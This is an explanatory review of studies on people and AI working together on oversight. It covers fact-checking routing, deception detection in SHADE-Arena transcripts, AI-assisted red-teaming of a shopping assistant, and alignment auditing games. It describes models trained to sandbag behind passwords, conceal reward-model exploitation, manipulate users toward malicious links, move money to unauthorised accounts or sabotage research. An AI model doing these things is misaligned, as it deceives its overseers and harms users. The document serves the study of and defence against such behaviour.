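Even the best form of assistance would not have been enough if people had judged every sentence. The AI was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. The people's majority vote was right on between 82% and 87% of them, depending on which of the paper's two figures is correct. Assistance would have had to raise people's accuracy above 92% to improve on the AI on these sentences. Routing meant that people did not have to judge them. In a later round, people with AI help did better over the whole set than people without it, but still worse than the AI alone.

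The AI's accuracy also affects which form of assistance is best. If people responded to the AI's output on all sentences as they did on the 280, showing them only quotations would help most when the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. Above that, people would do slightly better if they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, but from about 76% the AI alone would do better than people with its help. This rough calculation suggests that showing people a verdict is rarely the best choice when the AI could decide the case itself. Jain and colleagues also tried varying the form of help with the AI's confidence, but this did not improve on using a single form.

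Accuracy was 89.3% with routing alone and 91.3% with routing and quotations. However, some of the raters who saw quotations had taken part in the earlier experiments and become better at the task. In the final round, practised raters without AI help reached 90.3% after routing, and those with quotations reached 90.5%. About half of the two-point gain may therefore come from practice, and possibly more, since the final round collected fewer ratings per sentence.

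Some forms of help also became harmful as raters gained practice. On the 280 sentences, practised raters were right 74.1% of the time without AI and 70.0% when they saw everything the AI produced, including its confidence. An audit team that tests an assistant on new auditors should therefore test it again once those auditors have experience. Every form of assistance also made raters slower.

### A wider test with GPT-5-mini

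Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including factual questions, logic puzzles, reading comprehension on long stories, and science questions written for specialists. The questions from three of the sources were about whether the AI in a conversation or agent transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Three to five people from a group of 420 Prolific workers also answered each question.

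The researchers dropped one source because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of its questions correctly, which left people almost nothing to add. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate the confidence figures and choose cut-offs, and tested both on the other 952. The table shows how often the AI and the people's majority vote were right.

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 390 | 266 |
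| AI wrong | 85 | 211 |

Of 952 questions, the AI alone answered 656 (68.9%) correctly and people alone answered 475 (49.9%). People were right and the AI was wrong on 85 questions, so always knowing which to believe would raise accuracy to 77.8%. The best routing rules, which choose between the AI's answer and the people's, reached 69.3%, or four more correct answers than the AI alone out of a possible 85 (4.7%).

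A gain of four answers could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small. Even the best cut-off in hindsight would not have helped much, as it would have reached only 69.5%.

Routing failed because it sent only nine of the 85 questions to people. GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 65% on the questions that only people got right and 52% on those that neither got right. A low confidence cut-off therefore tends to select questions that neither people nor the AI can answer before those where people would help. Raising the cut-off sends people more questions that the AI gets right and they get wrong.

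### Confident mistakes about deception

Confidence was least useful on the three sources about deception, which are the closest to a safety audit. On these, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Its AUC, the measure used for the X-ray AI, was about 0.50, the same as guessing. Recalibrating can't fix this, because it only changes the number assigned to each level of confidence.

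These sources also seem to offer the most room for improvement. They supplied 19% of the test questions but 33% of those that only people got right. The largest potential gain was on SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which AI agents do office tasks and some also carry out a hidden harmful task. A perfect chooser would have scored 21.9 points higher there than the AI alone, but routing produced no gain.

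Much of that potential may be luck, which no routing rule can learn to predict. People were right on 42.2% of the SHADE-Arena test transcripts and the AI on 57.8%, but about two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would probably have beaten both. If people's answers had been unrelated to the AI's, people would have been right and the AI wrong on about 18% of the transcripts by chance, not far below the actual 21.9%.

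The labels are also a problem, because Xu and colleagues counted a SHADE-Arena transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed its hidden task. An agent that tried and failed would count as harmless, and a rater who flagged the attempt would be marked wrong, even though failed sabotage should be reported in an audit.

People and GPT-5-mini seemed to catch different things. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor secretly tried to manipulate the user. People caught social tricks that GPT-5-mini missed, such as steering a user towards finding a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini caught technical threats such as suspicious links. On SHADE-Arena, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, and GPT-5-mini found wrong amounts buried in routine work. Xu and colleagues suggest routing cases by type of threat instead of by confidence. This makes sense if an auditor can tell in advance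 which type to look for, but the pattern comes from few cases and nobody has tested the idea on new ones.

### Two suggestions instead of one

The researchers also tested two forms of assistance on 191 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The results below come from the 122 of these that were in the test set.

In top-2 assistance, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The accuracy of people's individual answers rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

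| | Without AI help | With two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's main answer was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The gain was clear only where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the increase could have been due to chance, and people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but people were no less accurate on these questions than without help. Still, people who mainly learn to copy the AI's correct answers can't do better than the AI alone. Over the whole test set, routing with top-2 assistance also reached 69.3%, no better than routing without it.

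*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. With the forms of assistance it tested, raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. In those cases, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the assistance worked, although the raters were there to correct the AI's errors and had become worse at it.

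### Splitting a question into subtasks

In subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of nine smaller ones and answered them. People answered the smaller questions on which GPT-5-mini's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into one.

Subtask delegation worked on factual questions that require several separate look-ups. Majority-vote accuracy on 20 of these was 55%, compared with 45% for people without help and 30% for the AI alone. On reading comprehension, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people handled almost none of the subtasks and the AI alone also scored 62.5%, so the improvement came from replacing people rather than helping them. Accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on the specialist science questions because they require several pieces of expert knowledge at once. Over all 122 questions, subtask delegation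 scored 29.5%, lower than both people without help and the AI alone.

The answers to all 17 questions about deception were wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to make the user click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the evaluation of this conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and GPT-5-mini answered all of them confidently without involving a person.

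Random yes-or-no answers would have been right about half the time, so the combined answers probably didn't address the question. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, such as whether each part of a conversation fits its stated goal. This might fix the gardening case. But each step of a deception can look harmless, so an audit team that splits up a transcript should probably still have someone read all of it.

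### Why routing helped in one study and not the other

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI alone, low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People alone, low-confidence items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Gain from routing | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

The rows for people use majority votes. When the confidence of Jain and colleagues' AI was low, its accuracy fell much further than people's, so people became more accurate than the AI. Xu and colleagues' AI also did worse when its confidence was low, but people's accuracy fell with it. That AI's confidence was reasonably well calibrated after adjustment, with an average gap of about eight points between stated confidence and accuracy. To decide which cases should go to people, an AI's confidence therefore has to indicate where people would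 do better, as well as being well calibrated, and that depends partly on the people.

The task probably explains much of the difference. A person with a search engine can check most factual sentences, but searching won't help much with a logic puzzle or a chemistry problem written for specialists. Xu and colleagues' result on factual questions was similar to Jain and colleagues', with a gain of 1.7 points from routing, but that is only three questions out of 180 and could be a coincidence. The fourth extra correct answer came from the specialist science questions, where the right option was always listed first.

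Rater skill also matters. Jain and colleagues' raters all did one kind of task, and their majority vote was seven points behind the AI. Xu and colleagues' raters had experience rating AI but lacked the specialist knowledge that many questions required, and they were 19 points behind. They were also allowed to use AI tools, but not to rely on them entirely. If many raters did use these tools, they may have made some of the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini.

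### What experts and stronger models would change

Neither study used domain experts as raters. Experts would probably answer correctly more of the questions that GPT-5-mini gets wrong, particularly in science, which would raise the highest accuracy that any combination of people and AI could reach. They would also make simple routing more useful. If experts were right on 60% of the 122 low-confidence questions (an invented figure), sending them all 122 would raise overall accuracy by about 2.9 points. So the same cut-off could fail with one group of people and work with another. Better raters may still gain little from assistance, as Jain and colleagues found with practised raters. It is also unclear who counts as an expert on deception by AI agents, since few people have much experience of reading transcripts of it.

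Replacing GPT-5-mini with a stronger current model would raise the accuracy of the AI alone and probably leave fewer questions that only people get right. In the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol on Wikipedia claims, for example, people added less than half a point. A stronger model might also be better at recognising its own mistakes. Routing would then capture a larger share of the possible gain, but that gain would be smaller.

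But a better AI rater won't necessarily be more accurate at judging the outputs of a better model, and the models that developers need to rate are improving too. The sentences in Jain and colleagues' study came from a version of Gemini that is now more than two years old. Newer models probably make fewer factual errors, and the remaining errors may be harder for both people and AI raters to find.

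## Auditors finding failures in a shopping assistant with AI help

The raters who checked Gemini's sentences judged outputs that researchers had chosen for them. An auditor who tests an AI system also has to think of things to try and write up the results. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) gave students AI help with all of this while they looked for failures in a shopping assistant. The recorded success rate of the students' attacks more than tripled. But the students left most of the AI's labels and draft reports unchanged, and the study relied on their own verdicts about which attacks had worked. We therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from better attacks and how much from a change in how the students judged them.

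### Six activities and who does them

Park and colleagues call their method Human-Agent Audit Collaboration. They based it on earlier research into audits by ordinary users and on 15 meetings with three practitioners who audit AI in online retail. The method divides an audit into six activities. An activity is automated if an AI agent does it without anyone reviewing each result, augmented if an agent makes a proposal that a person can change or reject, and reserved if a person does it without an agent.

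| Activity | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explore: choose what to send to the system | Augmented: the Scenario Generator proposes messages | Auditors tend to improvise, and beginners know few tactics |
| Inspect: read the reply and decide what to do next | Reserved for the auditor | The auditor should control where the test goes |
| Reflect: identify possible failures | Augmented: the Detector flags them | A harmful sentence is easy to miss in a reasonable reply, but AI is unreliable at judging whether it matters in context |
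| Report: write up the findings | Augmented: the Report Generator writes a draft | Writing is tedious, so auditors leave out valid findings |
| Synthesize: group findings from many audits | Automated: the Synthesizer sorts them | Recurring failures are hard to see in separate reports |
| Review: decide which findings matter | Reserved for practitioners | Someone has to judge what a pattern means for the system |

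Park and colleagues did not test this division against another one, and they say that others are possible.

Auditors send the assistant messages, called probes, to make it fail. The Scenario Generator's probes are of five types: false claims of legitimacy, false premises, pressure to comply, attempts to move the assistant away from its role or limits, and direct measurements, such as whether the assistant treats different groups of customers alike.

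### Twelve minutes with AI and twelve without

Seventy-one students on one university course tested the assistant in class in February 2026. Most had no experience of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Each student spent 12 minutes working with the Scenario Generator, Detector and Report Generator, and 12 minutes working without them. Thirty-six started with these AI tools and 35 started without them. The students chose their own products and types of failure, and tried to find as many failures as they could.

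| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 248 | 310 |
| Recorded successes | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure targeted per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The rise in the success rate is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00045). Thirty auditors did better with AI, six did worse and 35 recorded no success in either session. AI may still have improved those 35 auditors' chances, because a typical auditor sent only three to five probes per session and most probes failed. Even if every auditor had had the same chance of success on each probe, roughly 30 of the 71 would have recorded no success.

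With AI, auditors sent 25% more probes, covered 24% more product categories and tried about a third more strategies. The larger number of probes partly explains the wider range of strategies. The increase in types of failure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. As a group, the students tried every strategy even without AI, but only two or three people tried some of them. The median number of auditors who tried a given strategy rose from 10 to 21.5 with AI. AI therefore did little to widen the coverage of a team of 71, but it could do much more for an audit with two or three people.

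These results suggest augmentation. They can't show complementarity, because Park and colleagues did not let the AI conduct an audit alone.

### Suggestions as ideas and as anchors

Auditors didn't have to use the Scenario Generator. Thirty-three sent only probes it generated, 21 sent only ones they wrote themselves, and 17 sent both.

| Probes | Recorded successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 34 of 178 | 19.1% |
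| Auditors' own, in the session with AI | 17 of 132 | 12.9% |
| Auditors' own, in the session without AI | 11 of 248 | 4.4% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The difference between the last two is more surprising, since people wrote both sets of probes, and it accounts for most of the overall improvement. If the AI-written probes had succeeded only as often as the auditors' own probes in the same session, the success rate would still have risen from 4.4% to 12.9%.

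Park and colleagues suggest that auditors learned from seeing the AI's strategies, and some students described learning this way. But 21 auditors never used a generated probe, and everyone in the AI session also had the Detector's opinion when deciding whether an attack had worked. The auditors may have written better probes, or they may have become more willing to call a reply a failure. Half the students used AI first, so one test of learning would be whether they did better in their later session without AI than the other students did in their first.

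The suggestions could also anchor auditors, meaning that the first ideas they saw limited their later ones. Six students said this had happened to them. One noticed their own probes starting to follow the AI's style. Another found the suggestions useful when they had no idea where to start, but not when they already had a clear plan. But 24 students said the AI had helped them think of attacks they might otherwise have missed. Nobody measured how closely the students' own probes resembled the suggestions, so the study shows that anchoring is a plausible risk but not how large it is.

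Experienced testers seem to have used suggestions more loosely. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, watched 11 industry practitioners use a tool that rewrites attack prompts from the viewpoint of an invented person and suggests further changes. All 11 edited the results. Several treated the suggestions as brainstorming, and some said the AI's ideas had led them to different ideas of their own. One pointed out that most of the prompts sounded like someone describing a group from outside rather than like a member of it, a weakness that an outsider might miss.

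Practitioners who made more edits had more successful attacks (r = 0.79, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.94). This is weak evidence that editing improves attacks, because each edited prompt was another chance to succeed. The practitioners worked without AI first and with the persona tool last, by which time they had practised. Deng and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and warn against generalising from so few people. Three of the researchers also worked on the shopping study, so the two studies are not fully independent. An audit team could reduce the risk of anchoring by asking auditors to write down their own ideas before they see suggestions, though neither study tested this.

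### Labels and reports that auditors left alone

The Detector read each finished conversation and flagged possible failures in 275 of the 310 assisted turns (89%). A turn is one probe and the reply to it. Auditors entered the same failure type as the Detector on 264 of those 275 turns (96%) and the same severity on 222 (81%). They rated 43% of turns High or Critical with AI help and 14% without it.

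The Report Generator influenced the final record even more. Auditors submitted 150 of its 160 drafts unchanged. The median report was 52 words with AI and 16 without it, but the AI wrote most of the extra words. One student wrote that with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

Accepting a correct label is not over-reliance. Some students said the Detector caught safety problems they would have missed, while others said it flagged harmless replies. An auditor who agrees with the Detector 96% of the time adds very little to the record, whether its labels are right or wrong. The same was true of mammogram readers who adopted an AI's suggested rating.

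Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people something to think about, such as a suggested probe, from help that does the thinking for them, such as a finished assessment. Jain and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since their raters did best with quotations and no verdict. The distinction is less clear in the shopping study, because nearly half the students sent only AI-written probes, so many of them left the exploring to the AI as well.

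### Who decided that an attack had worked

The success rate is based on the auditors' own verdicts about the shopping assistant. According to the appendix, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, extracted each verdict from the auditor's written reflection and final report, and was instructed not to judge the assistant's reply itself. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the rate may therefore reflect changes in the auditors' judgement as well as in the attacks.

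When auditors had AI help, their final report was usually the Report Generator's draft. That draft relied on the Detector's analysis, and its template required a sentence on what the shopping assistant had done wrong or right. GPT-5.2 may therefore have recorded another AI's opinion as the auditor's.

The numbers also don't fit together. Auditors recorded only 51 successes with AI, so even if the Detector flagged all of these, at least 224 of its 275 flags were on turns without a recorded success. Had independent experts decided what counted as a success, we could conclude that at least 81% of the flags were false alarms. On the 259 turns without a success, the Detector's specificity would then be at most 14%. But no independent experts looked at the replies, so there are several possible explanations:

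- The Detector flagged nearly everything, and auditors left its labels in place even when they thought the assistant had behaved well.
- The Detector was often right, and auditors failed to recognise or record real failures.
- GPT-5.2 missed verdicts that auditors had expressed unclearly or had never written down.

The severity ratings seem to measure something other than whether an attack succeeded. Auditors rated 133 assisted turns as High or Critical, but at least 82 of these had no recorded success. Without AI, they gave these ratings to 35 turns but recorded only 11 successes. Perhaps they rated how bad the failure would have been if the attack had worked. If so, the higher ratings with AI could mean only that the Scenario Generator targeted more dangerous failures.

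Two checks would help and take fairly little work. Experts could reread all 558 turns without knowing which came from the AI sessions, as Park and colleagues recommend for future studies. The researchers could also run the Detector on the 248 turns from the sessions without AI, as the Kenyan clinics did when they ran their model in the background. If it flagged about 89% of those too, its flags would be little evidence of whether AI help had produced better attacks.

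### One model family and three agents at once

All the auditing agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and the shopping assistant also ran on Gemini 2.5. The agents may therefore share the assistant's blind spots, which could affect both the probes they suggest and the failures they flag.

In this study, however, the Detector's more obvious problem was that it flagged so much. The assistant's simple set-up may have contributed, because its instructions asked for a clear recommendation in three to five sentences but gave it no product catalogue. The Detector could therefore reasonably object to almost any specific product claim. A real shop's assistant, with access to stock and specifications, might give the Detector less to flag. Using a different model family for the Detector would reduce the shared blind spots but wouldn't necessarily make it more selective.

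Students had either all three agents or none. Some of the improvement could come from better probes, some from the Detector drawing attention to failures, and some from reports with clearer verdicts. Giving some auditors only the Scenario Generator and others only the Detector would separate these effects. This would help a team that wanted to keep the suggestions but drop the automatic verdicts.

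The results also come from beginners in very short sessions. Experts might dismiss more of the Detector's flags, or gain less from suggestions they could have thought of themselves. In longer sessions, students might have needed the AI more as they ran out of ideas, or checked its output less as they tired. Most attacks were a single message, but some failures appear only in a longer conversation. Park and colleagues added support for longer conversations after the experiment, so the 71 students did not test it.

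### What practitioners needed before acting

Park and colleagues then interviewed four practitioners for about an hour each. All worked at or with the same e-commerce platform, and their jobs included testing AI before release and tracking whether teams had fixed reported problems. They tried the audit tool, read some of the students' records and explored a dashboard that grouped the results by attack strategy, type of failure and product.

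They first wanted to know what share of attacks had succeeded. Ten successes in 20 attempts call for a different response than ten in 500, so the record has to include unsuccessful attacks. After that, their priorities differed. One practitioner started with the most common type of failure and asked whether the model was at fault or the system lacked a filter. Another would have escalated privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. A third wanted to know who had taken part in the audit and what the broad label "safety" covered, and the fourth looked at severity before frequency.

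One practitioner wanted to repeat a successful attack under the same conditions after developers had made a fix. That requires a record of the exact sequence of messages and the version of the assistant, not just a summary of the failure. Park and colleagues add that the record should identify which parts an agent wrote, what the auditor changed, and which versions of the auditing agents the team used. Otherwise, a fall in reported failures might only mean that someone had updated the Detector.

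The practitioners also wanted evidence about the auditing agents. They asked when someone had last updated the attack strategies, and worried that AI-written probes would become too similar. One described her team's job as managing "the red teaming agents" instead of doing the red-teaming.

The dashboard shows the auditor's judgement and the Detector's side by side when they disagree, but the two rarely disagreed about the type of failure. A practitioner who sees no disagreement risks correlation neglect, which means treating the two judgements as independent when the auditor may have accepted the Detector's label. Agreement would be more informative if auditors recorded their verdict before seeing the Detector's.

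### Manual and automated attacks on the same puzzles

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed security puzzles in which 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts to break 30 systems built on language models between February 2024 and March 2025. A player who solved a puzzle received a code that the platform could verify, so nobody had to judge whether an attempt counted as a success.

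Players who typed every attempt by hand solved 47.6% of the puzzles they tried. Those who used automation solved 69.5% and had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the comparison is largely about persistence. A person usually directed the automation, so the study doesn't compare people with an AI agent that works alone.

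The size of the advantage is uncertain because players chose their own methods, and those who wrote scripts probably knew more about security and were less likely to give up. Mulla and colleagues also initially labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so players who tried a few messages and left lowered the manual success rate. Successful manual players were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, but few people would write a script for a puzzle they could solve by hand in two minutes.

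Mulla and colleagues, who work for the AI security company Dreadnode, recommend that people devise strategies and software try variations. That is sensible, but their results don't establish it. Players solved 63.1% of the puzzles on which they mixed manual and automated sessions, and 76.9% of those on which they used only automation. Players may have started mixing methods because they were stuck, which would make mixing look less effective than it is. The evidence on which puzzles suit people is also inconsistent. Mulla and colleagues say automation has an advantage in systematic searches, yet they report that manual players solved puzzles requiring such searches a median of 13 minutes faster.

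*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that human and AI red-teamers receive. People can turn a description of the context into a strategy. Agents need detailed instructions about methods, but they can test systems through any interface. People usually evaluate their results after an attack, while an agent uses the evaluation during the attack to decide what to try next, so evaluation errors can misdirect its whole search. An attacking agent that relied on the shopping study's Detector could have counted about nine in ten of its probes as successes and had little reason to look for worse failures.

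## Searching models for hidden behaviours with people and with agents

The students who tested the shopping assistant could report any failure they found, but in an alignment audit, investigators search a model for a particular unintended or concealed behaviour without knowing what it is. Researchers have tested both people and investigator agents on models with planted behaviours, and neither found them reliably. Agents can hold thousands of conversations with a model, but they often ignored useful clues or lost the important ones in their summaries. In one test, a person who read the transcripts an agent had scored highest identified all three saboteur models, while the agent identified only one in its own report. No published study seems to have compared people and agents on the same models under equal conditions.

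### Auditing games with human teams

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a flaw, and a blue team that doesn't know what the flaw is tries to find it. The researchers then know the right answer, which they wouldn't in a real audit.

Samuel Marks and colleagues published such a game in March 2025. Four human teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during RLHF, and to conceal that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

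Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show how often people succeed at this, because the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%.

Marks and colleagues also introduced a way to get around the concealment, in which an auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training a model to keep a secret when it answers as an assistant may not stop it from revealing the secret when it writes as someone else.

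A later game went much worse for the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could detect sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities by doing badly on tests. The red team trained five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

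The blue team had three or four people and 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They flagged all three harmless models and only one of the two sandbagging models, so their sensitivity was 50% and their specificity was zero. They were right about one of the five models, and would have been right about three if they had called every model harmless.

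The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct example made the sandbaggers perform at full ability, and the team identified the one they had missed. But this training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Developers could therefore use such training to remove sandbagging even when they can't tell which models are doing it.

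With one blue team and so few models, the game can't provide reliable error rates, but it does show how easily a determined red team can provoke false alarms. Real models also have harmless oddities, though nobody plants them to mislead auditors.

### Anthropic's auditing agents

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Agents can start fresh as many times as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents for different parts of an audit.

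| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden objective from the March 2025 game | Right in 13% of single runs and 42% of pooled ones |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour that researchers specify | 88% of runs distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it |
| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations and look for anything worrying | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

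The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. In one run, it used these tools to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. Searching the training data and examining internal activity were both key to success, so an outside auditor who can only chat with a model may be much less likely to succeed.

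Single runs often failed because the investigator fixated on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. If single runs succeed 13% of the time and fail independently, at least one of four will be right 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 75%. The pooled result therefore suggests either that many investigators fixated on the same wrong idea or that the combining agent often failed to recognise the right one.

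Even these figures may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the investigator. The red-teaming agent's result also depended on people reviewing the many transcripts it produced. A commenter on the post pointed out that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, sandbagging on research and writing expected test answers directly into code.

### How an agent works through AuditBench

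Testing an agent on one planted objective can't show whether it would find others. AuditBench, published in February 2026, has 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. One model defers to users even when they are wrong, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. The stronger method both rewarded concealment and penalised confessions.

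The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Each run had four steps:

1. The agent receives instructions to find the planted behaviour. It can chat with the target and has at most one additional tool.
2. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, or very roughly 19,000 words.
3. It lists ten predictions about the hidden behaviour.
4. Another model checks whether any of the ten is right.

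The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every target with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. The table shows the main results.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, making it write the user's message, or making it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Choosing first words, with a helper model that writes many prompts | 51.6% |
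| Making the target write the user's message, with the same kind of helper | 53.2% |
| Making the target continue plain text, with the same kind of helper | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an agent that holds test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The same three techniques were useless when the agent had to apply them itself, but the most effective of all when a helper model applied them. The helper wrote varied prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the results.

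The type of target mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder training against confessing, and in 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger training. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool reached over 80% on models trained on documents, perhaps because models reproduce those documents when made to continue plain text. Nobody knows which kind of target a real model with a hidden behaviour would resemble, so the 58% is a poor forecast for a real audit.

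AuditBench is also easier for the agent than a real audit would be. The agent knows that there is something to find, and it succeeds if just one of its ten predictions is right. Since every target has a planted behaviour, the success rate measures only sensitivity. An agent wouldn't be penalised for accusing every model of something, although the people in the sandbagging game failed because of false accusations.

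### Good clues that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested some of their tools without the agent, by checking whether the output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

The simplest is that the agent didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could make the target continue plain text, it never did. When it could choose the first words of a reply, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

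Tools could also distract the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions as it did without them, and in half of those runs it used the questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. This helped the agent find the model that deferred to users, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found a model that secretly prioritised animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 when it had no tool. Trying to make the targets more honest did more harm, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have.

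The third cause is that recognising what a clue means is harder than confirming a guess. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. An interpretability tool showed that the target was representing the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong hint. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested for the cheating.

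Sometimes the agent did make good use of a clue. In a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the same kind of tool revealed internal activity related to governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. However, this model was among the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the tool might help less with a new model.

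### How far this resembles experts with AI

The agent gave good information too little weight, as did the radiologists who had accurate predictions when they read chest X-rays. With the helper model, the agent did not have to decide when and how to use a technique, much as clinicians in Nairobi did not have to ask for feedback because AI Consult's checks were automatic. The agent's preoccupation with Petri's ideas resembles the anchoring that some of the students described.

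But the radiologists only had to decide how much to believe an answer to their question, whereas the agent received a hint and had to work out what question to ask. Telling the agent how accurate the tool is, or training it to trust the tool more, wouldn't give it the hypothesis it lacked.

Ignoring the tool was also more reasonable for the agent than for most of the radiologists, because CheXpert outperformed most of them, whereas several auditing tools made the agent perform worse. AuditBench doesn't measure how much weight the agent gave to its own evidence and to the tool's, so it can't show whether the agent made errors such as correlation neglect.

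The remedies differ too. Developers can rewrite an agent's instructions, add a helper or replace the underlying model, and then repeat all 896 runs, but nothing comparable is possible with a department of radiologists. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

### No equal contest between people and agents

Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective in March 2025, but this result is hard to compare with the 13% or 42% for agents on the same model. Each human team tried once, while Anthropic had developed its investigator on that same game. A team of people and a single run of an agent also differ greatly in time and cost. Anthropic adds that its agents sometimes struggled in ways people wouldn't, for example by losing track of a long investigation.

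The closest thing to an equal comparison between people and AI models involved auditing interactive 3D worlds, not looking for concealed behaviour in a model. *WorldAuditBench* (2026) gave about ten computer science PhD students the same task information and examples as recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and scored both groups' reports by the same rules.

A fair test for alignment audits would give people and agents the same targets and tools, with budgets that a developer might realistically choose between. It would also need harmless models, to count false alarms, and a third group in which people work with agents. Recruiting enough auditors would be the main expense, since each person could try each target only once.

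### A person reading what an agent found

Anthropic has tested one way of combining people and agents that resembles its real audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless models. All five were based on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

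The researchers used a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. The work was divided as follows:

- Petri turned about 700 short instructions into about 2,100 test conversations, scored each one for concerning behaviour and wrote summaries and an overall report.
- Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, studied the results, read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and judged each model.

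Bowman classified all five models correctly within two hours. He was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs and put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each harmless model. Petri's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

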